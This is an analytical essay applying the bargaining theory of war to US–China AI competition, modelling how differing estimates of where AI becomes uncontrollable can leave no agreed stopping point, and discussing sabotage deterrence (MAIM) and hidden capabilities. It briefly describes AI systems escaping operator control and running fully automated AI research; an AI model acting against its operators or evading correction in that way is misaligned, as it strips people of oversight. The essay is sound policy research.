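# Mutual Optimism, Private Information and Disagreement over AI Danger Thresholds

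## The bargaining theory of war and the idea of an AI danger threshold

In political science, the bargaining theory of war treats war as a failure to reach a deal. Two states that want the same territory, resources or influence can negotiate a division or fight, and fighting destroys lives and wealth that both would rather keep. The theory is an attempt to explain why governments that understand this sometimes fight anyway. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave the theory the form that most later writers use.

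In 2025 and 2026, several writers applied the bargaining theory of war to competition in advanced AI, chiefly between the United States and China. In this setting, the rivals would bargain over how far to develop a technology that might give one of them power over the other, but might also escape its developers' control. Governments can disagree about how close that loss of control is. A government that expects it soon has a reason to stop soon, while one that expects it much later, or never, has little reason to stop at all. If their beliefs differ enough, there may be no level of capability at which both would agree to halt.

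A race between the United States and China to build superintelligence is partly hypothetical. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds it far from clear that China is trying to be first to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. It adds that talk of a race could push Beijing into one. The reasoning below applies to any two states that could each gain by going further than the other.

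### Why a settlement should exist

Fearon's puzzle is why governments fight when both sides know beforehand that war is costly. Whatever division of the spoils a war ends in, they could have agreed to it in advance and avoided the costs of fighting. Fearon set aside wars started by irrational leaders and wars whose leaders take the gains while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. He asked about leaders who weigh the full cost to their countries. An explanation of war between such leaders has to show what kept the two sides from a deal that both would have preferred, not just that war looked attractive.

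Several familiar accounts fail that test. Anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, means that nobody will stop a state from attacking, but not that attacking is better than a bargain. Another account is that each side expected the benefits of war to exceed the costs, but a settlement might have given both sides more.

Suppose states A and B dispute a prize of size 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and otherwise B does. Whoever wins, A loses cA and B loses cB from the fighting itself, measured in the same units as the prize. War is then worth p − cA to A and (1 − p) − cB to B. These sum to 1 − cA − cB, which is less than the 1 they could share in peace.

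Let x be A's share in a settlement. A prefers the settlement to war if x is greater than p − cA. B keeps 1 − x and prefers that to war if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, or equivalently if x is less than p + cB. So both sides prefer a settlement to war whenever x is between p − cA and p + cB. This interval is the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, so higher costs of war leave more room for a deal.

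Fearon illustrates the bargaining theory of war with two people dividing 100 dollars. Either can force a fight that costs each of them 20 dollars and gives each an even chance of the whole sum. The fight is worth 30 dollars to each (half of 100, less 20), so any split from 31–69 to 69–31 leaves both better off than fighting.

The cost terms measure the cost of war relative to what a state could win by it. Two countries with little to take from each other therefore have high costs, even if a war would do only modest damage. A government that thinks everything is at stake has low costs, so its range is narrow.

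The result rests on three assumptions. First, there is one true probability that A would win, whatever the two governments believe it is. Second, neither side likes gambling for its own sake, so each would take a sure half of the prize over a coin toss for the whole. Third, the prize is divisible. Some prizes, such as a throne, cannot be split between claimants, and a quarrel over the Spanish throne set off the Franco-Prussian War. But states can add side payments, link one issue to another, or draw lots, as Mafia bosses seem to have done with construction contracts. Fearon therefore treated indivisible prizes as a logical possibility but gave them little weight.

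### When the sides disagree about who would win

The bargaining range above assumes that both sides accept the same p. Suppose instead that A puts its own chance of winning at pA, while B puts A's chance at pB. A will then accept no less than pA − cA, and B will concede no more than pB + cB. A deal both prefer to war exists only if A's minimum is below B's maximum, which means the gap between the two estimates, pA − pB, must be smaller than the combined cost of war, cA + cB.

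If pA = 0.7, pB = 0.4 and the cost to each side is 0.1, A insists on at least 0.6 of the prize and B offers at most 0.5. The estimates differ by 0.3, which is more than the combined costs of 0.2. The table compares this case with three others.

| A's estimate of its chance (pA) | B's estimate of A's chance (pB) | Cost to each side | Least A accepts | Most B concedes | Bargaining range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
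| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | none |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.8 |

Doubling the cost of war makes a deal possible again, even though the governments disagree as much as before. In the bottom row, each side underrates its own chances, and the range of deals both would accept is wider than if they agreed. Disagreement narrows the range when it takes the form political scientists call mutual optimism, in which each side expects to do well from conflict and the two expectations cannot both be right. With pA at 0.7 and pB at 0.4, A gives itself a 70 percent chance of winning and B gives itself 60 percent.

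The historian Geoffrey Blainey had made this the centre of his 1973 book *The Causes of War*. He wrote that wars "usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". A Kirkus review that year highlighted his description of war as "a dispute about measurements", with peace following once the combatants roughly agree on who is stronger. Blainey also held that a clear preponderance of power keeps the peace better than a balance does. That fits the arithmetic, since two sides are less likely to both expect victory in a lopsided contest.

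Fearon accepted the arithmetic of mutual optimism but rejected Blainey's explanation of why two sensible governments would disagree. Blainey attributed optimism to "moods which cannot be grounded in fact", which implies that leaders are irrational. Disagreement could also arise because war is complicated and analysts with the same facts reach different conclusions, or because one side has private information, meaning facts the other cannot observe, such as the state of its weapons or the patience of its public. Fearon counted only private information as compatible with full rationality, because he held that rational people with the same information should arrive at the same estimate. This standard is strict, and much of the argument about AI depends on whether it holds in that case.

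Even private information does not fully explain war. Each government should realise that its estimate leaves out whatever the other one knows. If they pooled their information, they would reach a common estimate and see the deals available to them. A full explanation must therefore include both private information and, in Fearon's words, "whatever it is that prevents its disclosure".

War does not require disagreement about strength either. Two states can agree on p while A does not know how much B minds the cost of fighting. A may then demand a large share and gamble that B will give way. Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), describe the same gamble when the uncertainty is about strength. A state that thinks its opponent is probably weak makes a low offer, and an opponent that is in fact strong rejects it and fights. They were replying to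 critics who call mutual optimism between rational states incoherent. In their account, optimism explains why neither side will offer good terms, but an explanation of war must also show how what the two sides do next leads to fighting.

### Why governments do not simply tell each other

One of Fearon's two answers is private information combined with an incentive to misrepresent it, by bluffing or concealing, to get a better deal. A state may win concessions by looking stronger or more determined than it is, and may fight worse if it reveals how it plans to fight. Plain statements are therefore hard to believe. If A went easy on B whenever B claimed to be resolute, B would always claim it, and A would learn nothing. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but three days earlier the German state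 secretary had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The 1904 war between Russia and Japan better illustrates a disagreement about strength. Russian leaders were almost sure they would win. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even if Japan attacked at once, and he had grounds for this estimate because Japan had far better intelligence on Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. Japan could not talk Russia out of its confidence, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have spoiled the plan. A costly signal, meaning an action that a bluffer would be unwilling to take, can persuade, but the obvious ones, such as mobilising troops, bring war closer.

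The other answer is the commitment problem, in which a deal both sides want fails because one of them could not be trusted to keep it later. This can happen even when neither side is hiding anything. Fearon's example is two gunslingers in a town with no sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings do not help, since the one who trusts wrongly may not survive the first. In the model, let A win with probability pf if it attacks first and only ps if it waits to be attacked. Once pf − ps exceeds cA + cB, no peaceful division will hold. This condition has the same form as the one for disagreement, but here the two sides agree on every number in it. Shifts of power over time create a similar problem. A rising state cannot commit itself to restraint once it is strong, so a declining one may attack now to avoid the peace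 it would have to accept later.

Both mechanisms have counterparts in AI. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* (2025), notes that satellite images give a fair idea of a rival's data centres, but its algorithms and the abilities of its unreleased systems are much harder to observe from afar. He considers commitment the more serious problem. The first state to build superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others, and nobody could then punish it for breaking its earlier promises. Delaney thinks such an advantage is more likely than not if only one state builds superintelligence. Fearon is among those who doubt this. Rendall and colleagues report that he thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

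### Danger thresholds and stopping points

In the bargaining model of war, states are uncertain about who would win. With AI, they are also uncertain about how capable a system can become before its operators lose control of it. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot correct it or shut it down. A state's danger threshold is the capability level beyond which it believes people could no longer control the system. A stopping point is a capability level at which rivals agree to halt or hold development.

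Each state has its own belief about where the danger threshold lies, but a stopping point requires agreement between at least two states. One government might expect to lose control of any system that can do AI research without human help, while another expects to manage such systems and sees danger only far beyond them, if at all. The first would want to stop before AI research is automated. The second would see stopping there as giving up years of medical, economic and military gains to avoid a danger it does not believe in. Whether a level in between would satisfy both depends on how far apart their thresholds are and on what each thinks it would give up by stopping, much as a peace settlement depends on how far apart two sides' estimates of a war's outcome are and on the losses they expect from fighting.

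In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also use the phrase "danger threshold", in a slightly different sense, when describing plans for a voluntary moratorium. Under these plans, the great powers would pause AI development once tests found hazardous abilities such as hacking or autonomous operation. They have little hope for the idea, because armed forces want exactly these abilities. Such tests show what a system can do, but two governments can read the same result and still disagree about whether people could control the system.

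A single line on a scale of capability is a simplification. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (2025), notes that superintelligence has no discrete threshold and that the gap between rivals matters more than when one of them reaches a given level. Most governments would also see something closer to a rising probability of losing control than a sharp boundary. Two governments with identical estimates of that probability could still want to stop at different places, because they may accept different levels of risk. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast this with an AI race, in which they fear officials might accept a risk above ten percent if the alternative were to fall behind. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), describe a United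 States that is 90 percent confident it could control superintelligence and that, on a realist model of how states behave, builds it despite the remaining 10 percent chance of a disaster that threatens human survival.

Mutual optimism also works differently when it concerns an AI danger threshold. If A and B both expect to win a war, one of them is wrong. If both believe the danger threshold is far off, they may both be right, and then they lose nothing by continuing development, as far as the threshold is concerned. But if the threshold is close, both are wrong, and neither hears doubts from the other that might make it slow down.

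### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known attempt to build a strategy on these fears is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), proposed by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's project before letting it gain sole possession of superintelligence. The measures would escalate from espionage and covert interference in training runs to open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, and finally to missile strikes and wider hostilities. Large data centres are easy targets, and building one deep underground would take three to five times as long. They expect states that know this to hold back from a bid for dominance. In their view, this standoff already exists by default, and the task is to stabilise it with clear warnings, inspections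 and data centres placed far from cities.

A state would sabotage a rival's AI project for fear that the rival will lose control of its system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and may then dominate everyone else. Either outcome is reason to intervene, so the state need not work out which would happen. Hendrycks and colleagues are most concerned about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does research at 100 times human speed. Even if the whole effort made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year. They think a recursion at full speed would probably end in loss of control and is also the most likely route to a monopoly on power.

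MAIM's name echoes nuclear deterrence, but MAIM relies on preemption rather than retaliation, as Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replying to their critics. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models another difference. In a nuclear standoff, the more destructive a war would be, the larger the prize needed to justify a first strike. In the model's race to build human-level AI, the point at which a state deploys its system does not depend on how severe the disaster would be. If that is right, fear of catastrophe alone would not hold back a front-runner, and deterrence would have to come from the threat of sabotage.

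Where each state places the danger threshold matters because the two fears lead to different demands. A state that fears loss of control wants nobody to build the system, while one that fears only a rival's dominance would be content to build it first. Suppose the leading state thinks the threshold lies well above the system it is training, and its rival thinks it lies just below that system. The leader expects to stay in control, so fear of losing control does not restrain it. Its rival warns of a shared disaster and threatens sabotage. The leader may well think the warning is a bluff, since a state that is behind gains from a halt whatever it privately believes. Hendrycks and colleagues concede part of this when they write that, without coordination, whether states start a recursion "depends on their probability of a loss of control".

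A government that doubts language models will ever lead to superintelligence might see no great danger in either the failure or the success of an American project. Delaney, reviewing the debate over MAIM, observes that this doubt is more common among influential people in China than in the United States. He puts the chance that China will expect American superintelligence to disempower it at about 70 percent. Given that, he thinks it about 60 percent likely that China would sabotage American development badly enough to delay it by six months, and about 60 percent likely that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives roughly a 25 percent chance that all three happen. The estimates are one analyst's guesses, and he treats the steps as largely independent, but even with fairly generous odds for each step, the full sequence probably would not occur.

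Supporters of MAIM can reply that it does not need a shared threshold. A project faces sabotage as soon as any capable rival finds it intolerable, so the most worried rival sets the limit for all. In an unpoliced race, by contrast, Rendall and colleagues warn that even responsible actors are likely to disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious of them may decide the outcome. But under MAIM the leader still has to know where its rival's limit lies and believe that the rival will act on it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence often works with vague limits. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. They add that if communication fails, early and limited sabotage can show that a limit has been crossed. That seems plausible between governments that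 agree some limit exists. But a government that sees no danger in what it is building has less reason to interpret a ruined training run as a warning about losing control of AI, and could just as easily interpret it as an attempt to steal its lead.

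## When two danger estimates leave no acceptable stopping point

Two governments that disagree about the danger of AI may still be able to agree on where to stop if their disagreement is small compared with what each would lose in a conflict over it. To show how small it has to be, the model below adapts Fearon's bargaining range, replacing his divisible prize with a scale of AI capability. The model is an illustration with arbitrary numbers, not a published result.

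### A bargaining range for capability

Let capability run from 0 to 100. State A is bold and puts the danger threshold at TA. State B is cautious and puts it lower, at TB. Each wants development to continue up to its own threshold and then stop, because it expects people to lose control beyond that point. Any compromise therefore lies between TB and TA, so A will think it too low and B will think it too high.

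A loses an amount a for each step that development stops short of TA, because it gives up medicines, income and weapons that it believes it could have had safely. B expects to lose b for each step beyond TB, because it thinks every further step makes loss of control more likely. If development stops at level s, A's loss is a(TA − s) and B's expected loss is b(s − TB).

If the two states cannot agree, they enter a conflict, which could involve sabotage, sanctions or war. Each hopes the conflict will secure its preferred line but expects to lose something, cA for A and cB for B. These amounts cover the damage from the conflict and the chance of losing it. A state accepts a proposed stop s if stopping there instead of at its preferred line would lose it no more than the conflict would. For A, this means a(TA − s) is no more than cA, so s must be at least TA − cA/a. For B, it means b(s − TB)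 is no more than cB, so s can be at most TB + cB/b.

A stopping point exists only if A's minimum is no higher than B's maximum:

TA − TB ≤ cA/a + cB/b

The left side is the disagreement about danger, measured in steps of capability. The right side is the number of steps A would come down, plus the number B would go up, to avoid a conflict. The worse a conflict would be for A and B, the more they can disagree and still find a stopping point both accept. They can disagree less if A puts a high value on each step it gives up, or if B thinks the danger rises steeply.

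Suppose A puts the threshold at 80 and B puts it at 50. Let a = 1, b = 2, cA = 12 and cB = 20, so B fears going a step beyond its threshold twice as much as A regrets stopping a step short of its own. A will come down cA/a = 12 steps and accept 68 or higher. B will go up cB/b = 10 steps and accept 60 or lower. Together they will concede 22 steps, but their estimates are 30 apart, so no level satisfies both.

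### Opening and closing the range

Evidence can create a range of stopping points that both sides accept, even if they still disagree about where the danger lies. If test results lower A's estimate to 75 and raise B's to 55, A accepts any stopping point at 63 or higher and B accepts any at 65 or lower. They can then stop anywhere from 63 to 65. Their estimates still differ by 20 steps, but agreement only requires a difference of 22 or less.

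A change in either state's estimate alone could have produced an acceptable stopping point. The only such point would have been 60 if A alone had lowered its estimate to 72, and 68 if B alone had raised its estimate to 58. Each government would therefore prefer that the other change its estimate. Evidence that could change these estimates might come from the dialogue on superintelligence described in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), through which the two countries plan to share testing methods and alert each other to serious incidents.

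Suppose that, after the estimates have moved to 75 and 55, both governments become more confident of winning a conflict. The expected costs fall to 5 for A and 10 for B. A now insists on at least 70 and B on at most 60, so once again no stopping point is acceptable to both, although neither has changed its view of AI's dangers.

A payment can also create a range of stopping points acceptable to both sides, even with the original estimates of 80 and 50. If development stops at 50, A loses 30. A would accept a loss of 12 to avoid conflict, so it needs at least 18 in compensation. B loses nothing at 50 and would pay up to 20, the amount it expects to lose from a conflict. A payment of 18 to 20 from B to A therefore makes a stop at 50 acceptable to both, provided that B trusts A to stay there and A trusts B to pay.

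| Case | Estimates (TA, TB) | Costs of conflict (cA, cB) | Payment from B to A | Lowest level A accepts | Highest level B accepts | Stopping points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 80, 50 | 12, 20 | 0 | 68 | 60 | none |
| Evidence narrows the gap | 75, 55 | 12, 20 | 0 | 63 | 65 | 63 to 65 |
| Both grow confident of winning | 75, 55 | 5, 10 | 0 | 70 | 60 | none |
| Original estimates with a payment | 80, 50 | 12, 20 | 18 | 50 | 51 | 50 to 51 |

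### How the expected conflict affects the result

If the loser of a conflict has to accept the winner's line, the original example already contains mutual optimism about victory as well as disagreement about danger. If defeated, A would have to stop at 50 and lose 30, while B would see development continue to 80 and expect to lose 60. A expects conflict to cost it only 12, so it must put its chance of losing at 40 percent or less. B expects a cost of 20, so it must put its own chance at a third or less. Those chances should add up to 100 percent, since one of them will lose, but they add up to 73 percent at most.

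If both states thought the odds of winning were even, A would expect to lose at least 15 from a conflict and B at least 30. Both would then accept a stop at 65, and any damage from fighting would widen the range of acceptable levels around it. When losses rise evenly, the average outcome of a conflict is a level both states would accept to avoid fighting, whatever odds they agree on and however far apart their thresholds are. Fearon's argument therefore applies here too, and disagreement about danger does not by itself rule out a deal.

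It was also optimistic to assume that the costs would stay at 12 and 20 as the estimates converged. Defeat is less bad when the rival's line is closer, so the expected costs of conflict would probably fall too, and the evidence would have to bring the estimates closer together than the table suggests.

The argument from shared odds fails if the danger arrives all at once. Suppose B believes that people lose control completely just above 50, with an expected loss of 60 however much further development goes. Level 51 is then as bad for B as level 80, so B gains nothing from a compromise between them. If the two states have even odds of winning a conflict, and we ignore the damage from fighting, B expects to lose 30 from a conflict, half of 60, so it refuses anything above 50. A still refuses anything below 65. They agree on the odds, but no stopping point is acceptable to both without a payment.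 The sharp threshold has made the dispute indivisible, like the quarrel over the Spanish throne. A payment would still work, because A needs at least 15 to stop at 50 and B would pay up to 30.

Governments that see a gradually rising risk are closer to the first version of the model, and their prospects depend heavily on how damaging they expect a conflict to be. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that it would remain very damaging, because he doubts that even a very advanced AI could give a state a reliable disarming strike or a near-perfect defence against nuclear weapons. A disarming strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse, and the target could add decoys or hide weapons. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the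 side willing to run more risk can win even if its armed forces are weaker. If he is right, a lead in AI should not make either government expect to win without heavy losses, and a frightened B could hold out against a stronger A.

But cA and cB are the costs governments expect, and governments may not share Fearon's view. Karl Mueller, in the same volume, stresses that leaders act on what they believe AI can do. If each government comes to think that superintelligence would neutralise the other's arsenal, the range narrows whether or not they are right.

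How bad defeat seems compared with losing control of AI also matters. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that its model unrealistically treats the two as equally bad, since states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. For B, this would make b large compared with cB, so B would accept few steps beyond its line. A thinks destruction is unlikely until much later, so it mainly fears defeat, and that fear may not be enough to make it stop far below its own line.

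### Paying a rival to stop early

The two states could agree to stop at 50, even though that gives B everything it wanted, because B can pay A to accept it. Each step down towards 50 adds only 1 to A's loss and takes 2 off B's, so B gains by paying for the whole distance. The smallest payment that makes any deal possible in the example is 16, which buys a stop at 52. With payments, the test is whether the combined loss from stopping is smaller than the combined loss from conflict. The combined loss is 30 from stopping at 50 and 32 from conflict, so only a narrow range of payments works.

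That comparison requires measuring A's and B's losses in the same unit, which the original condition did not. It also implies that if A lost more from each forgone step than B feared losing from each extra one, the deal with the smallest combined loss would have A pay B to tolerate a stop at 80. B might accept money for forgone income, but it is hard to see what would compensate a government for a risk to its whole population.

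States have used money to settle disputes before. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Fearon cites these cases to show that money can make almost any dispute divisible. He also notes that modern leaders find territory harder to trade than princes did, partly because nationalism has made giving it up more unpopular at home. A government that sold its leading position in AI development might face similar anger.

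Compensation could take forms other than money. Miles Brundage, in Kreps and colleagues, proposes making access to new chips, chip design tools and large-scale cloud computing conditional on meeting agreed safety standards, and offering early access to AI's commercial benefits. A promised share of the winner's gains could serve the same purpose, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that an equal split would remove the pressure to deploy first.

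The United States and China already bargain over several things that they could trade for limits on AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) covers their leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen. The two countries had proposed tariff cuts on about 30 billion dollars of imports from each other, and China could buy Nvidia's H200 chip under licence. But the AI agreement that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described afterwards was about keeping humans involved in major military decisions. He didn't mention a capability level at which either country would stop, or any link between AI limits and tariffs or chips.

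Chips are also poorly suited to this purpose. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own supply, so a licence may not be worth much to Beijing. The more useful the chips are, the more they help the buyer to develop the systems that it has promised not to build. Washington would also offer them only if it were the cautious side, and public statements suggest the opposite. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article in China's state-run Global Times, reports that President Trump described AI's critics as raising scenarios that will not happen, while Chinese experts warned that winning a race would not protect the winner from AI's risks. On that evidence, the United States resembles A, and China would have to offer the compensation. Yet Delaney observes, in his review of the MAIM debate, that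 influential people in China more often doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, which points the other way. Officials' public statements are weak evidence of what either government believes.

Trust is the hardest part. Suppose B pays 19 in advance and A stops at 50. A keeps the money whatever it does next, and it would lose 30 by staying at 50 but only 12 by resuming development and accepting a conflict, so it has a reason to resume. If A stops first and B is to pay later, B has a reason to keep the money. Paying in instalments would help, since A would lose future payments by breaking the deal. Brundage's conditional access works this way, and the supplier might also be able to switch off the chips remotely after a confirmed breach. But a supplier that could switch them off at will might do so when the buyer had broken no rule, so the buyer would need some protection too.

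### Why disagreement about danger is different

Two rivals' chances of victory sum to one, but both states face the same danger threshold, which is a fact about the technology. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) calls loss of control a "public cost" because it threatens both the developer and its rival. A and B can both be too pessimistic about the threshold, both be too optimistic, or have estimates on either side of it.

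A territorial settlement can prevent a war even if it rests on a bad estimate. Suppose two states divide a territory equally when A would have had a 90 percent chance of winning all of it. A has settled for less than it could have expected, but the states have still avoided a war. By contrast, an agreement to stop AI development at 64 works only if people can control systems at that level. If the true threshold is 60, the two governments have avoided a conflict with each other but still lost control of their AI systems.

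After the evidence had moved the estimates to 75 and 55, every available stopping point was between 63 and 65. B thought all of them were at least eight steps too far, but would accept one because it expected a conflict to be worse. A compromise between two estimates is too risky in the more cautious state's judgement, and nothing in the bargaining moves the result towards the true threshold. If B alone had revised its estimate, from 50 to 58, a deal at 68 would have become possible. If the true threshold were 60, that deal would be unsafe, and B's original estimate, though also wrong, would have protected both states better.

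The worst case for safety is joint optimism about danger, in which both states think the threshold is far off. Suppose A puts it at 85 and B at 75, with the original costs of conflict. A accepts 73 or higher and B accepts 85 or lower, so both accept any level from 73 to 85, and negotiations would be easy. If the true threshold is 60, each of those levels is at least 13 steps past it. The ease of reaching a deal depends on how close the two estimates are to each other, regardless of how accurate they are. Reaching a deal is the whole aim of a peace settlement, but here the agreed level must also fall below the true threshold.

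On the other hand, A has a reason to want its mistakes about danger corrected. In a dispute about power, a state that learns it is weaker than it thought has to accept a worse bargain. If A learns that the threshold is at 60 and not 80, it gives up gains it had expected but would never have enjoyed, and it avoids a disaster that would have struck it too. Rendall and colleagues treat a shifting balance of power and loss of control as separate risks of an AI race. A government facing both may welcome evidence about loss of control and guard its evidence about the balance of power, even when the two come from tests of the same system.

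### What a single scale leaves out

The model has only two states. With more, they can all agree on a stopping point only if every bold state's minimum is no higher than every cautious state's maximum. If a third state puts the threshold at 90 and will come down only ten steps, it refuses anything below 80, which rules out the range from 63 to 65 that the other two would accept. Those two could still stop without it, but they would be limiting themselves while the boldest state went on. Cautious states would also have to decide which of them pays the boldest state, and each would prefer that another did.

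A government also doesn't hold a single firm estimate of the threshold. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), writing for OpenAI after interviews with senior national security leaders, found enough uncertainty about AI's future to allow "radically different, and often incompatible" pictures of international security. Suppose A thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 100. Its average estimate is 80, but at 80 it would think there was an even chance that people had already lost control. If it will accept no more than a 10 percent risk, it should stop at 64. Suppose B is more certain and puts the threshold between 45 and 55. By the same rule, it should stop at 46. Their preferred stopping points are 18 steps apart, although their average estimates are 30 apart. With the original costs of conflict, both would accept stopping anywhere from 52 to 56. So a bold government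 that admits how little it knows may be easier to bargain with than its average estimate suggests.

The estimate may also differ within a government. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that military planners, intelligence analysts, laboratory scientists and political leaders in the same country can think about uncertainty differently. TA may then depend on which of them has the leader's attention, and could change after an election or a dismissal without any new evidence. A government might also set different thresholds for different developers. If A trusts its own laboratories to keep control up to 80 but trusts B's only up to 60, A will think a common limit between the two is stricter than necessary for its own laboratories and too lenient for B's.

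An AI system can be excellent at hacking and poor at long-term planning, so a single scale cannot capture its capability, and two governments may fear different abilities. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that catastrophic risks could arise at different stages of AI development, some of them long after AI reaches human level. People might gradually hand over so much to AI systems that they lose control of society, even if each system does what its users want. A limit on one measured ability would not prevent that. Yet having several abilities to negotiate over could make agreement easier. If government A cares most about AI for scientific research and government B most fears systems that can copy themselves and act without supervision, they could allow the first and restrict the second, as far as developers can build one without the other.

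## The case that hidden information is the obstacle

The examples so far did not explain why A and B estimate the danger threshold differently. The two governments may have seen different evidence. American officials may know of failed tests and accidents in American laboratories that Chinese officials have never heard about, and vice versa. Both estimates could then be reasonable. If the governments pooled their evidence, their estimates would probably move closer together, perhaps enough to create a stopping point that both accept. They do not pool it because showing the evidence would reveal secrets, and neither has much reason to believe the other's summary without seeing the evidence.

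This argument adapts Fearon's account of war through private information, but the private information is about AI danger instead of military strength. It is appealing partly because it explains disagreement without assuming that either government is foolish.

### Japan's problem in 1904

During 1903, Russia and Japan exchanged proposals over Korea and Manchuria. The Tsar and his advisers were not eager to fight, since they saw a war in Asia as an expensive diversion of resources to the wrong place. But they believed that Japan would not dare to attack and would have to settle for less, so they made no real concessions. Japan decided on war in February 1904. According to Fearon, almost all historians who have examined the case closely think that Japan would have compromised if Russia had done the same.

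If the Russian leaders' near certainty of victory meant 90 percent, they gave Japan a 10 percent chance of winning, while the Japanese chief of staff gave it 50 percent. With that 40-point gap, a peaceful division would have suited both sides only if their combined costs of war exceeded 40 percent of the value of what they were disputing.

Much of this gap came from things Japan knew and Russia did not. Britain, a recent ally of Japan, understood the Japanese army better than other European powers did, so an outsider could grasp the facts. But if Japan had demonstrated its strength convincingly enough to change Russian minds, Russia might also have sent reinforcements, which would have worsened Japan's odds. Fearon noted that nobody had yet worked out the theory for concealed capabilities, and said only that concealment plausibly helps explain some disagreements about power.

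A government whose laboratory has found that systems above a certain capability level evade control would face a similar problem. Its rival might dismiss a summary of the findings as a ploy. Letting the rival's scientists examine the system would be more convincing but could also teach them how to build it. A state that believes it is ahead has the most to lose from sharing that knowledge. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists improving a rival's strategic capabilities and disclosing sensitive information among the risks of joint safety work.

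The comparison with 1904 is imperfect, because Russia learned nothing about its own army from information about Japan's. AI laboratories in different countries often build similar systems, so a failure of control in one country may be a warning about systems in another. Exchanging evidence should therefore be worth more to both sides than it was to Russia and Japan.

### What rivals cannot see

As Delaney notes, satellites can show a country's data centres but not the algorithms that run in them, so rivals remain uncertain about what its systems can do. He expects this uncertainty to grow as developers keep their most advanced models to themselves for longer.

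Developers were already keeping some of their most capable models private in 2025. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August, it had another model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did not plan to release for months. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) says it is increasingly normal for companies to keep systems in-house that are considerably ahead of their public ones. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), Charnock, Moreno and colleagues add that developers increasingly use such models to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter fully automated research, so the activity most likely to provoke a rival is also among the hardest for that rival to observe.

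Test results can be equally obscure. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) points out that states have strategic reasons to conceal the models they use in diplomacy, intelligence and security, as well as the tasks, data and standards they use to evaluate them. A rival might learn that a state's model had passed that state's own tests without learning what the tests required.

Accidents are probably the most direct evidence about loss of control, but they can be hard to interpret even for people with access to the records. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that outside investigators of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's AI agents had so much material that they had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents". A foreign government reading a short official account would know much less than the investigators did. But some of what it lacked would not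 be private information in Fearon's sense, because nobody knew it, and sharing can only resolve the part of a disagreement that comes from facts somebody already knows.

Both problems arise with a laboratory's safeguards. Miles Brundage, in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, observes that the documents companies publish with new models typically report outside testing that lasted days or weeks. A rival can read those documents but cannot learn from them how well the same safeguards would hold in a more capable system. The company may not know either. Brundage thinks nobody yet understands how to control such systems reliably.

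Much of this information belongs to companies, and their governments may not have it. Foreign observers do not always distinguish between the two. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites Xiao's research on Chinese military writers, who saw a sign of American state power in the success of AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind system that plays the board game Go better than any human. If Beijing likewise treats company secrets as state secrets, it could suspect Washington of hiding an accident that Washington had not heard about.

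### Arnold's observability problem

Deterrence by sabotage depends on knowing when to act. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that the United States and China are both likely to misjudge this. Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to watch, he argues, but they are poor guides to progress when an advance comes from better algorithms, a new architecture or more efficient use of data. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which cost considerably less and needed much less infrastructure than leading American models. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

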